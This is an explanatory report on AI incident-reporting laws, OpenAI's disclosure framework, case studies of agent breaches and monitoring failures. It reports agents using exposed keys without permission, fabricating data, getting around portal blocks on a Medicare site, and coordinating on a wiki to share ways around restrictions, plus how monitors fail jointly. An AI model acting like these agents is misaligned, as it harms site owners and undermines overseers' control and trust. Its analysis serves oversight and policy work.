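A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many tasks and is not "high-risk" as the Act defines it. The Act classifies the most capable of these models as having systemic risk. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

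The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines for the companies that signed it. It keeps Article 73's deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days and adds a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a company's model, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Companies update their reports at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep their records of it for at least five years.

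The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A company that hasn't signed still has the duty under Article 55, but it has to show in some other way that it complies.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, which the law defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or have started to. They must report a *critical safety incident*, a term that covers four kinds of event:

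- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The deception clause is unusual because it applies even when nobody has been harmed. It excludes deception in a test that the developer designed to provoke it.

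New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered only incidents on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version uses California's definition instead. The act differs from California's law mainly in its reporting deadline, which Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave as 72 hours when she signed the act in December 2025.

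| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
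| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Any of the four critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, imminent danger | Frontier developers | An incident that may soon kill or seriously injure someone | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | California's definition | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

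### One break-in under three laws

Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI agent how many kettles a supplier has in stock, a figure the supplier doesn't publish. The agent finds a password that a programmer left in public code, logs in to the supplier's server, copies the stock list and logs out. It reads no personal data, damages nothing and hurts no one. The agent runs on a frontier model whose developer has signed the EU Code.

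In the EU, Article 73 does not apply, because checking stock is not a high-risk use. Even if it were, none of the listed harms has occurred. It is less clear whether the Code requires a report. An agent that enters a stranger's server with a found password has arguably carried out a cyberattack, but the Code requires reports only of *serious* breaches. The supplier might well consider this one serious, but the developer makes the decision and could argue that the breach was minor because the agent copied only one list of kettles. If the developer does consider it serious, it has five days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

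California would not require a report. Its clause on unauthorised access covers access to a frontier model's weights, not to someone else's stock list. Losing control of the agent doesn't count either, because nobody died, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The agent may have deceived the supplier by using another person's password, but the deception clause covers only a model deceiving its own developer. New York would not require a report either, because it uses the same definition.

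Small changes to the facts can change whether the incident must be reported. If the agent also deleted the login from its own record so that the developer's monitors would miss it, the deception clause could apply, and the developer would have to judge whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. If the server belonged to a hospital and a patient died because the login disrupted life-support equipment, the incident would probably be reportable in both states and under the Code.

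But in both the kettle case and the hospital case, the agent used a password it had no right to use, and it could not have known how fragile the machine it was accessing was. An engineer who wants to prevent the next break-in could learn about as much from either case, yet the law may require a report only of the hospital case. All three systems also send the report to an authority, so the supplier might not hear about even a reported break-in.

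### OpenAI's reports of model misalignment

OpenAI's voluntary framework would cover the stock-list case. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports from the previous six months, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. OpenAI uses the term broadly, for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. A case can be covered even if nobody was harmed and the model has not been released.

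One of the six cases in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* closely resembles the invented one. A model looking for earnings figures to answer a routine question searched for exposed access keys and used one without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source. In another case, a user wanted a source for an answer the model had calculated correctly, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it.

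Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then find out what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
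| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, or may require notifying a third party | None |

OpenAI can therefore publish a case that stayed inside its own systems within days, while one that reached another organisation's systems may take much longer. The delay is defensible because the company has to establish what its agent touched, tell the other organisation and give it time to close the hole before a public report shows others how to exploit it. But this leaves the cases outsiders would most want to hear about without a deadline. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (Varghese) reports that the July breach of Hugging Face would have followed the slower schedule. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a one-line notice as soon as it opens such a case and adding the details later.

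OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident but treated thousands of posts that its agents wrote to a dormant German wiki as a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The new targets require much faster reporting than OpenAI's earlier practice. According to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered the six cases between 16 April and 9 August, which was 153 to 38 days before publication. OpenAI admits that it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. Discovery can also come late. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates an incident that matches the uploaded source to October 2025, and Financial Express says OpenAI discovered that case on 25 May 2026. If both describe the same event, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it,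 and no reporting deadline could have started before then.

OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and don't measure how often models misbehave. Readers also can't tell how many flagged cases the company decided not to publish. No outside body enforces the framework, though OpenAI says it is working on more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and on a way to report such incidents to the US government. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties and includes a section on critical safety incidents.

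### Public incident databases

Anyone can look up incidents in several public databases, which together hold thousands of cases. They gather them in different ways.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from the public, and editors check them before they appear. It covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment, and has a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to search news sites for reports of AI-related harm and classify them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts AIID cases by cause, type of harm and other features, which makes them easier to analyse, but it lacks any incidents the AIID has missed.

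All of these databases depend heavily on journalists. The Air Canada chatbot story spread around the world because a grieving man took the airline to a tribunal and won. A customer who loses $45 to the same kind of error will probably not pursue it, and no reporter will hear of it. The databases are especially likely to miss harm that builds up in small amounts across many people, and harm in places and languages they don't follow closely. Failures that a company notices internally almost never get in unless the company publishes them or somebody leaks them.

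This makes trends in the databases hard to interpret. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 1,000 one year to 800 the next, while journalists become more interested in AI and cover 10% of incidents instead of 5%. The database would add 50 cases in the first year and 80 in the second, a 60% rise, even though incidents fell by 20%.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An estimate like this makes it easier to tell whether a change in the number of reports reflects a change in the number of incidents. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. They also note that AI incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from a case, and that most of the leading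 contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) come from civil society rather than from the companies that hold the logs.

### Proposals for a better system

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed a system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents and could voluntarily report others, while members of the public would have a separate channel. The channels would compensate for each other's weaknesses, because companies may not disclose failures unless the law requires it, a legal list of incidents will always be incomplete, and customers may notice harm that the company's monitors missed. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study of an emergency room in which reports from healthcare staff most often identified new incidents, but reports from patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped.

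Reports from different channels don't match unless every channel collects the same information. To address this, the OECD introduced a common framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the kind and severity of the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues also proposed a reporting template, with guidelines on monitoring, because they had found that inconsistent definitions and records make incidents hard to compare.

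Even with a shared reporting form, people can count incidents differently. OpenAI's first September report concerned 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. These could count as one incident or as 27. Sidhu and colleagues say nobody has settled when one incident ends and the next begins, or how to count a single fault that spreads through many separate products.

Wei and Heim studied established incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, rail and dams. They found that a single system rarely succeeds both in helping people learn from incidents and in holding someone responsible for them. A regulator that fines people for the mistakes they report will get few frank reports. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for the two aims.

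They also found that industries with complicated supply chains tend to collect reports from many sources. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others. Drug regulators use one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different people. Eight of the nine industries have something beyond independent databases like the AIID. The AI industry may need a similar range of reporting channels because the developer, the deployer and the customer each know a different part of what happened, as with the shop's refund.

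The comparison shows what established systems look like, but it is weaker evidence of whether they work, because Wei and Heim chose industries for their robust reporting and had none without it for comparison. Still, there is a plausible mechanism by which separating learning from punishment would work, and aviation has tried it for half a century.

### Near misses and aviation's confidential reports

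In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The best argument for reporting near misses is that they reveal the same fault as an accident, but earlier and more often. Suppose an AI agent makes an error twice a week, and the error causes harm one time in a hundred. On average, nearly a year will pass before the first harm, with about a hundred chances to notice the fault in that time. If the law requires reports only of harm, none of the earlier errors has to be reported. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries include near misses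 in their monitoring, while the AI industry has no widely used system for doing so.

One objection is the workload. An AI service might handle five million agent tasks a day. If the agent attempts something forbidden in one task out of 10,000, and a filter stops it each time, the company has 500 near misses a day. At two hours per report, it would need 125 full-time employees just to write them up, and the recipients would struggle to find the important ones. Another objection is that companies may be less candid if a lawyer can quote each report against them, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do with OpenAI's flags.

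American aviation encourages candid reporting by separating the people who read the reports from the people who punish. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but handed the reports over to NASA within a year, expecting pilots to tell more to an agency that could not take away their licences. NASA removes the names of the people involved before it shares anything. If a pilot sends a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the FAA will generally impose no penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

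NASA's confidential reporting system receives on the order of 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. This is good evidence that many professionals will describe their own mistakes when doing so protects them. The evidence that the reports prevent accidents is weaker. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, so we can't tell how much the reports contributed. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't measure how often something happens, so confidentiality would not make the AI databases a better guide to trends.

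The reporting burden looks manageable if companies don't have to report every event separately. They could count common kinds of blocked action and describe in detail only those that are new or could have caused harm. OpenAI did something like this when it put 27 altered summaries into one report.

Confidentiality would be harder to copy. An unnamed report rarely identifies its writer among hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report that an unreleased agent rewrote its own instructions might point to one of them even with every name removed. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes, so the immunity protects them, whereas an engineer at an AI company would often be reporting on her employer's product. Immunity for her would not protect the company from a lawsuit, so the company might still prefer that she said nothing. Pilots also have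 a stronger personal interest in each other's mistakes than an AI developer's staff do, because pilots are on board when something goes wrong.

Aviation's experience therefore supports mandatory reports of actual harm and a voluntary channel for near misses, run by a body that doesn't issue fines. It gives little support to penalising companies for failing to report every near miss. California's deception clause nevertheless takes that approach for one narrow kind of event. A developer may have to report a model that deceived it even if nobody was hurt, and a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to a million dollars. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports with the developers' names removed. If the summaries contain no cases of deception while companies keep describing such behaviour in their own publications,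 either the reporting threshold is too high or the companies are interpreting it in their own favour.

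## Why do warnings fail to reach those who could act?

An incident report is useful only once it reaches someone who can stop the agent, repair the fault or warn others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for three months. Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, released in parliament on 23 November, show where the warning was for part of that time.

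### The Medicare breach

Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and read internal files.

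The direct harm was small because the portal holds totals rather than patients' records. The table traces the warning from one holder to the next, in Australian time. Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from the released emails.

| From | To | Time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, 12 August | Up to 54 days | Detection |
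| OpenAI has documented the breach | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | About 29 days | Internal investigation |
| OpenAI sends the email | Agency staff see it, 11 September | 35.5 hours | Choice of channel, and an inbox that staff checked once a day |
| Staff see the email | Agency tells the national cyber centre, 15 September | 4 days | Recipient's procedure |
| Cyber centre learns of the breach | Prime minister's office learns of it, about 19 September | 4 days | Recipient's procedure |

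The agent got in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in Australia, according to the released emails, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also dates the entry to June. News reports disagree about the date. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, an Associated Press story, gives 18 July, which must be a mistake for 18 June.

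*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, in Tom's Hardware, reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84 days. That figure counts from the American date of the entry to the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days.

### What caused each delay

Detection took longest. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted it to search through billions of past training and evaluation runs. By October the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Few organisations could afford to look for old incidents on that scale, which is a good reason to catch them while the agent is still running.

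The Australian government didn't notice the breach either, although the portal had repeatedly denied the agent access and the agent had created a test file on the server. Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed this, Cyprus Mail reported. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

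OpenAI then held the warning for about four weeks. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as attributing the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". That explanation is plausible, but the notice was still inaccurate after the checking. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone into a system. Its public account at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. During the four-week delay, Services Australia didn't know about the hole in its portal, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

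OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it received hoaxes. But OpenAI knew people in the Australian government. Emails released by the Australian Department of Industry (2026) show an OpenAI representative working with officials in August 2025 to arrange the announcement of a new office. One of these officials, though not a security contact, could probably have found the right person with a phone call.

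Agency staff saw the email on a Friday afternoon and began checking the claim on Monday. By Tuesday they had confirmed the weakness, and they told the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day. The news took until about the following Saturday to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. According to Gallagher, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

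The agency had some reason to check first, given the hoaxes, but it could have told the cyber centre on Friday that it had an unconfirmed message from OpenAI. OpenAI had faced the same choice in August and also decided to make sure before telling anyone.

### The German wiki

OpenAI eventually warned the organisation it had harmed in the Medicare case. OpenAI's agents had also been writing to a German-language wiki for programmers since May, and the public learned of this from outside researchers. After the Hugging Face breach, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the web for other traces of AI agents. They asked a language model which kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

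The researchers published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and counted about 18,000 posts by agents. About 17,000 of these were on DSEWiki, which people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. Although the agents had permission only to read the web, they used the wiki to swap answers to timed research questions and share ways around their restrictions.

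Several pieces of evidence pointed to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". A name alone proves little, but 98.5% of the DSEWiki edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI trains and runs models. OpenAI's page-reading tool also usually fetched the same page within minutes of an edit. The researchers could see only what the agents had posted, not the reasoning stored at OpenAI, so they could not tell whether the agents were in training or in a test.

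A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Later that month the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). On 21 June someone using internet addresses registered to OpenAI began browsing the wiki, and the posts almost stopped the next day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI found the agents and shut them down.

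The moderator spent about five more weeks repairing the site. If OpenAI's staff knew by then whose posts these were, they could have sent the moderator a short message explaining what had happened and whether to expect more. The agents came back briefly on 1 and 2 July.

OpenAI acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident" on 5 September, 76 days after the first visit from its addresses. It had filed the case under research, but it handled the Hugging Face breach through its security incident procedure, and that breach became public the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). So the company could move quickly when the procedure for a case included telling people.

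A less innocent explanation comes from two people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters story, also quotes OpenAI's denial that its legal team discouraged investigation. The sources are anonymous. The two explanations could both be true, because a company that is already embarrassed has little incentive to move a case out of the research category.

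Two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar incidents, and one of them says the company refused to tell them. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

Publication brought in more people who could help. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had identified at least 12 more affected websites within five days of publication. On one of them, an FBI site for crime statistics, agents had used access keys that other people had left exposed online. A public page at Vanderbilt University had recorded the agents' queries along with one user's key, so the key remained exposed where its owner was unlikely to look.

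### Partial views of the same event

In both cases the evidence was split between organisations. OpenAI had the Medicare agent's instructions and actions but could not inspect the rest of Services Australia's server. The agency had the server but no way of knowing that an AI company's research question had prompted the requests. The wiki's moderator could see and delete the posts, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

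Ordinary commercial use further divides the evidence among the businesses that deploy a model. In their NIST study, Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers don't know how their models are used unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it to them. If a model invents return policies at many shops, each shop may treat its one complaint as an isolated mistake and never tell the provider.

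Contracts and privacy law also discourage companies from sharing what they know. Rao and colleagues quote Pratt and Tanjaya's warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. The shop can't simply forward the trace of its mistaken refund to other retailers, because the trace contains two customers' names and purchases. It could send a description of the fault instead, but somebody would have to write it and check that it identified nobody.

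Privacy does not explain the two OpenAI cases well, however. The agents were working for OpenAI itself, not for a customer, so the company could have told the moderator "these are our agents" without disclosing anyone's data.

Fear of legal trouble and embarrassment fits these cases better. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, the Australian government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. A company's lawyers can foresee this and advise saying little until the facts are clear. Competition makes this worse, because the first company to disclose its incidents may look more careless than a rival that has found just as many and kept quiet. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of competitive pressure and of the low priority companies give to openness across the industry.

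### Nowhere obvious to send the warning

One NIST participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security weakness, and added, "Unclear still." OpenAI's email to Services Australia illustrates the confusion. An agent had already broken in, but the company presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to the inbox for vulnerability reports, which normally warn that somebody could break in. The email described what the agent had done, but staff used that inbox for less urgent messages.

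Public databases give people a place to report incidents, but their entries can be unreliable. The OECD's software created three entries for the wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the incident with the Hugging Face breach, although the researchers and OpenAI both treat the two as separate. Anyone using these entries to count incidents by year would get the wrong total for three years. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* is better because it links to the researchers' full account, but like the OECD entries, it appeared only after the news was out.

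A warning can also reach the right company without prompting anyone to intervene. On 27 June, 12 days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. The responders traced it to evaluations and decided they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. From the source of the traffic, the responders could tell who had started it, but not whether the agents were still doing what the test required. A company needs to decide in advance who must check this and who may halt a run before the answer is known.

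### Sharing between companies and a central body

AI developers can already warn each other privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help when one developer discovers an attack that also works on other developers' models. It also reduces the fear of embarrassment, because a member can warn its rivals without making the problem public.

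The two parties that most needed a warning in 2026 were a government agency and a wiki moderator, and neither would have received one through an information exchange among AI developers. The exchange is also private, so outsiders can't count how often members share information in time for others to act, and there is little public evidence of how well it works.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more open system, with a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every company affected. Rao and colleagues cite the paper's finding that no central reporting body exists. The wiki researchers could have used such a centre. They had evidence about OpenAI's agents on several organisations' websites, and the centre could have contacted the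 site owners as well as OpenAI.

The proposal is untested for AI, and the Australian case suggests that founding a centre is not enough. Australia had a national cyber centre on 10 September, but OpenAI wrote to the agency instead. After the agency told the centre, another four days passed before the coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard. A central body therefore needs a rule that directs reports to it, such as a legal duty to use it, and a list of people its staff must call.

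### Named contacts and deadlines

Naming a contact in advance is the cheapest remedy. If Services Australia had given AI companies the number of its round-the-clock security centre, the warning would have reached analysts within minutes instead of sitting in an inbox for 35 hours, and they could have started work before the weekend. But a named contact could not have shortened most of the 92-day timeline, because only about nine of those days came after the email. A volunteer who runs an old wiki is also unlikely to be on any contact list, so developers would still need staff to find the owners of damaged sites and write to them.

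A fixed reporting deadline would address the four-week delay while OpenAI investigated. New York's coming law sets a limit of 72 hours. Counted from 12 August, that limit would have required OpenAI to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it would notify the authorities within days, and both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

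However, Services Australia has itself often missed deadlines for handling data breaches. The agency reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 71% of these cases it took at least 50 days to report the breach after becoming aware of it, compared with OpenAI's four weeks, according to the federal audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* adds that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Many of the breaches involved criminals tricking people into giving up their login details, so they differ from a break-in by an agent, but the problem of slow internal assessment is much the same.

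A reporting deadline could even delay the discovery of incidents. It starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that expects trouble from every discovery might search its old logs less thoroughly. Australia would have heard even later, or never, if OpenAI had not carried out its review. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to avoid discovering incidents by treating a late report more harshly than an incident that a company finds and reports itself.

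### The risk of false early reports

The main objection to faster warnings is that early reports are often wrong. Suppose a company's review turns up 300 suspected break-ins, of which 100 prove real. If it warns everyone immediately, 200 organisations will each spend two working days investigating for nothing, wasting 400 days in total. Checking first for four weeks would avoid that but leave the other 100 organisations exposed in the meantime. The better choice depends on what an intruder could do in those four weeks. False warnings can also make people take later ones less seriously. Hoaxes were one reason nobody at Services Australia treated its inbox as urgent.

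A provisional notice avoids much of this conflict. The company can name the system and the date, describe what it knows and how sure it is, and send corrections later. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". This is practical as well as courteous, because the recipient has evidence that the sender lacks. Services Australia, for example, confirmed the weakness in its portal about a day after it began checking.

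Corrections have to reach everyone who relied on the original account. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 24 September Australia's deputy prime minister, Marles, reassured the public that the agents' visits to three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". Four days later OpenAI included those three organisations in its account of the unauthorised access.

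## What goes wrong when monitoring depends on one central point?

When different organisations hold the evidence and the power to act, as in the wiki case, an obvious remedy is to have one organisation collect the records, look for problems and act on them. A single mistake by that organisation then affects everyone who relies on it.

The kitchen-appliance shop may already rely on its AI provider in this way. The provider may store the only copy of the chatbot's conversations (central collection) and run the only classifiers that look for misuse (central detection). It can also close the shop's account or withdraw the model (central control). If central collection fails, many customers lose records at once. A fault in central detection affects every machine that uses the monitor, and a wrong command from central control takes effect everywhere. Some of the best-documented failures of collection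 and detection come from ordinary computing rather than AI services.

### Records that never arrive

Microsoft collects security logs for businesses that use its cloud services, and those businesses search the logs for intruders. In September 2024 it rolled out a fix for a bug in its log collection service. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the fix triggered a second bug in the programs that upload the logs, and from the evening of 2 September some of them failed to upload all the logs. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September, but engineers took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, repeatedly restarting the programs. The missing data included sign-in records and security alerts, and Microsoft could not recover some of it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft eventually solved the problem by undoing a change to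 the service.

Customers had little chance of noticing, because everything else kept working. Microsoft told them in a notice, which Business Insider obtained, that the fault "only affected the collection of log events". No evidence has emerged that attackers took advantage of the gap, but some of that evidence would have been in the missing logs. A hash chain would not have revealed that events were missing.

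AI products can have similar gaps. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not appear in the central activity log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. The researchers noticed the missing entries because they knew which ones to expect.

An operator can get the same advantage by having each machine send a harmless test record every minute and raising an alarm when one doesn't arrive. Every machine has to send its own because a malfunction may affect only some machines, as happened with Microsoft's uploading programs.

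### One bad file on millions of machines

CrowdStrike sells software that watches its customers' computers for attacks, and it frequently sends that software new files describing attackers' techniques. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, among others, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, going by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then many machines were stuck restarting repeatedly. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be online again.

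CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new kind of detection rule that expected 21 pieces of data, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests and the first rules it released all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so they didn't expose the mismatch. The program that checked each file before release also assumed that the software would supply 21 pieces, so it approved the first file that needed a real value in that position. Customers' machines then tried to read data that didn't exist and crashed. CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for such files, in which a few machines would receive them first.

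A monitor that uses machine learning caused the next large failure. Cloudflare carries traffic for about 20% of the world's websites and uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions duplicated entries in a file that this model reads (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 entries and the software had room for 200, but the new file had more than that. Much of Cloudflare's traffic failed from about 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, and the last services recovered at 17:06. The outage affected services including ChatGPT, OpenAI's video app Sora and Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

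Customers on Cloudflare's newer software got error pages. The older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked people. The second kind of failure would be harder to notice in an AI safety monitor, since a classifier that still returns scores appears to be working.

On 5 December an urgent change to a security tool brought down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to a new setting that reached the whole network within seconds, without the gradual rollout that the company used for new software. Repairs were slow because Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own products. Some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that had also failed.

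AI providers also have outages. Deb's *ChatGPT outage resolved* describes a ChatGPT outage on 25 July 2026 that lasted hours and also affected the coding agent Codex and the interface that businesses use. A later outage halted many users' automated work, according to The Standard's *ChatGPT restores service after login and loading outage*. Neither report gives a cause. If the shop's chatbot ran on Claude and the shop used an OpenAI model to check the chatbot's replies, such an outage would stop the checks while the chatbot kept running.

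### How much a second monitor helps

A second monitor helps only when it catches dangerous cases that the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous cases (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

Now suppose half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of attack that was in neither one's training data. Both monitors miss those cases, which are 5% of the total. Each misses another 5% for reasons of its own, and these overlap by chance in about 0.05² = 0.25% of cases. Together the monitors miss

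0.05 + 0.05² = 0.0525, or 5.25%

which is more than five times as many as if they were independent. Adding monitors with the same weakness soon stops helping:

| Monitors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half the misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

A worse monitor can therefore be the better second choice if its misses are independent of the first monitor's. If the first misses 10% of cases and the second misses 30%, both miss the same case only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time.

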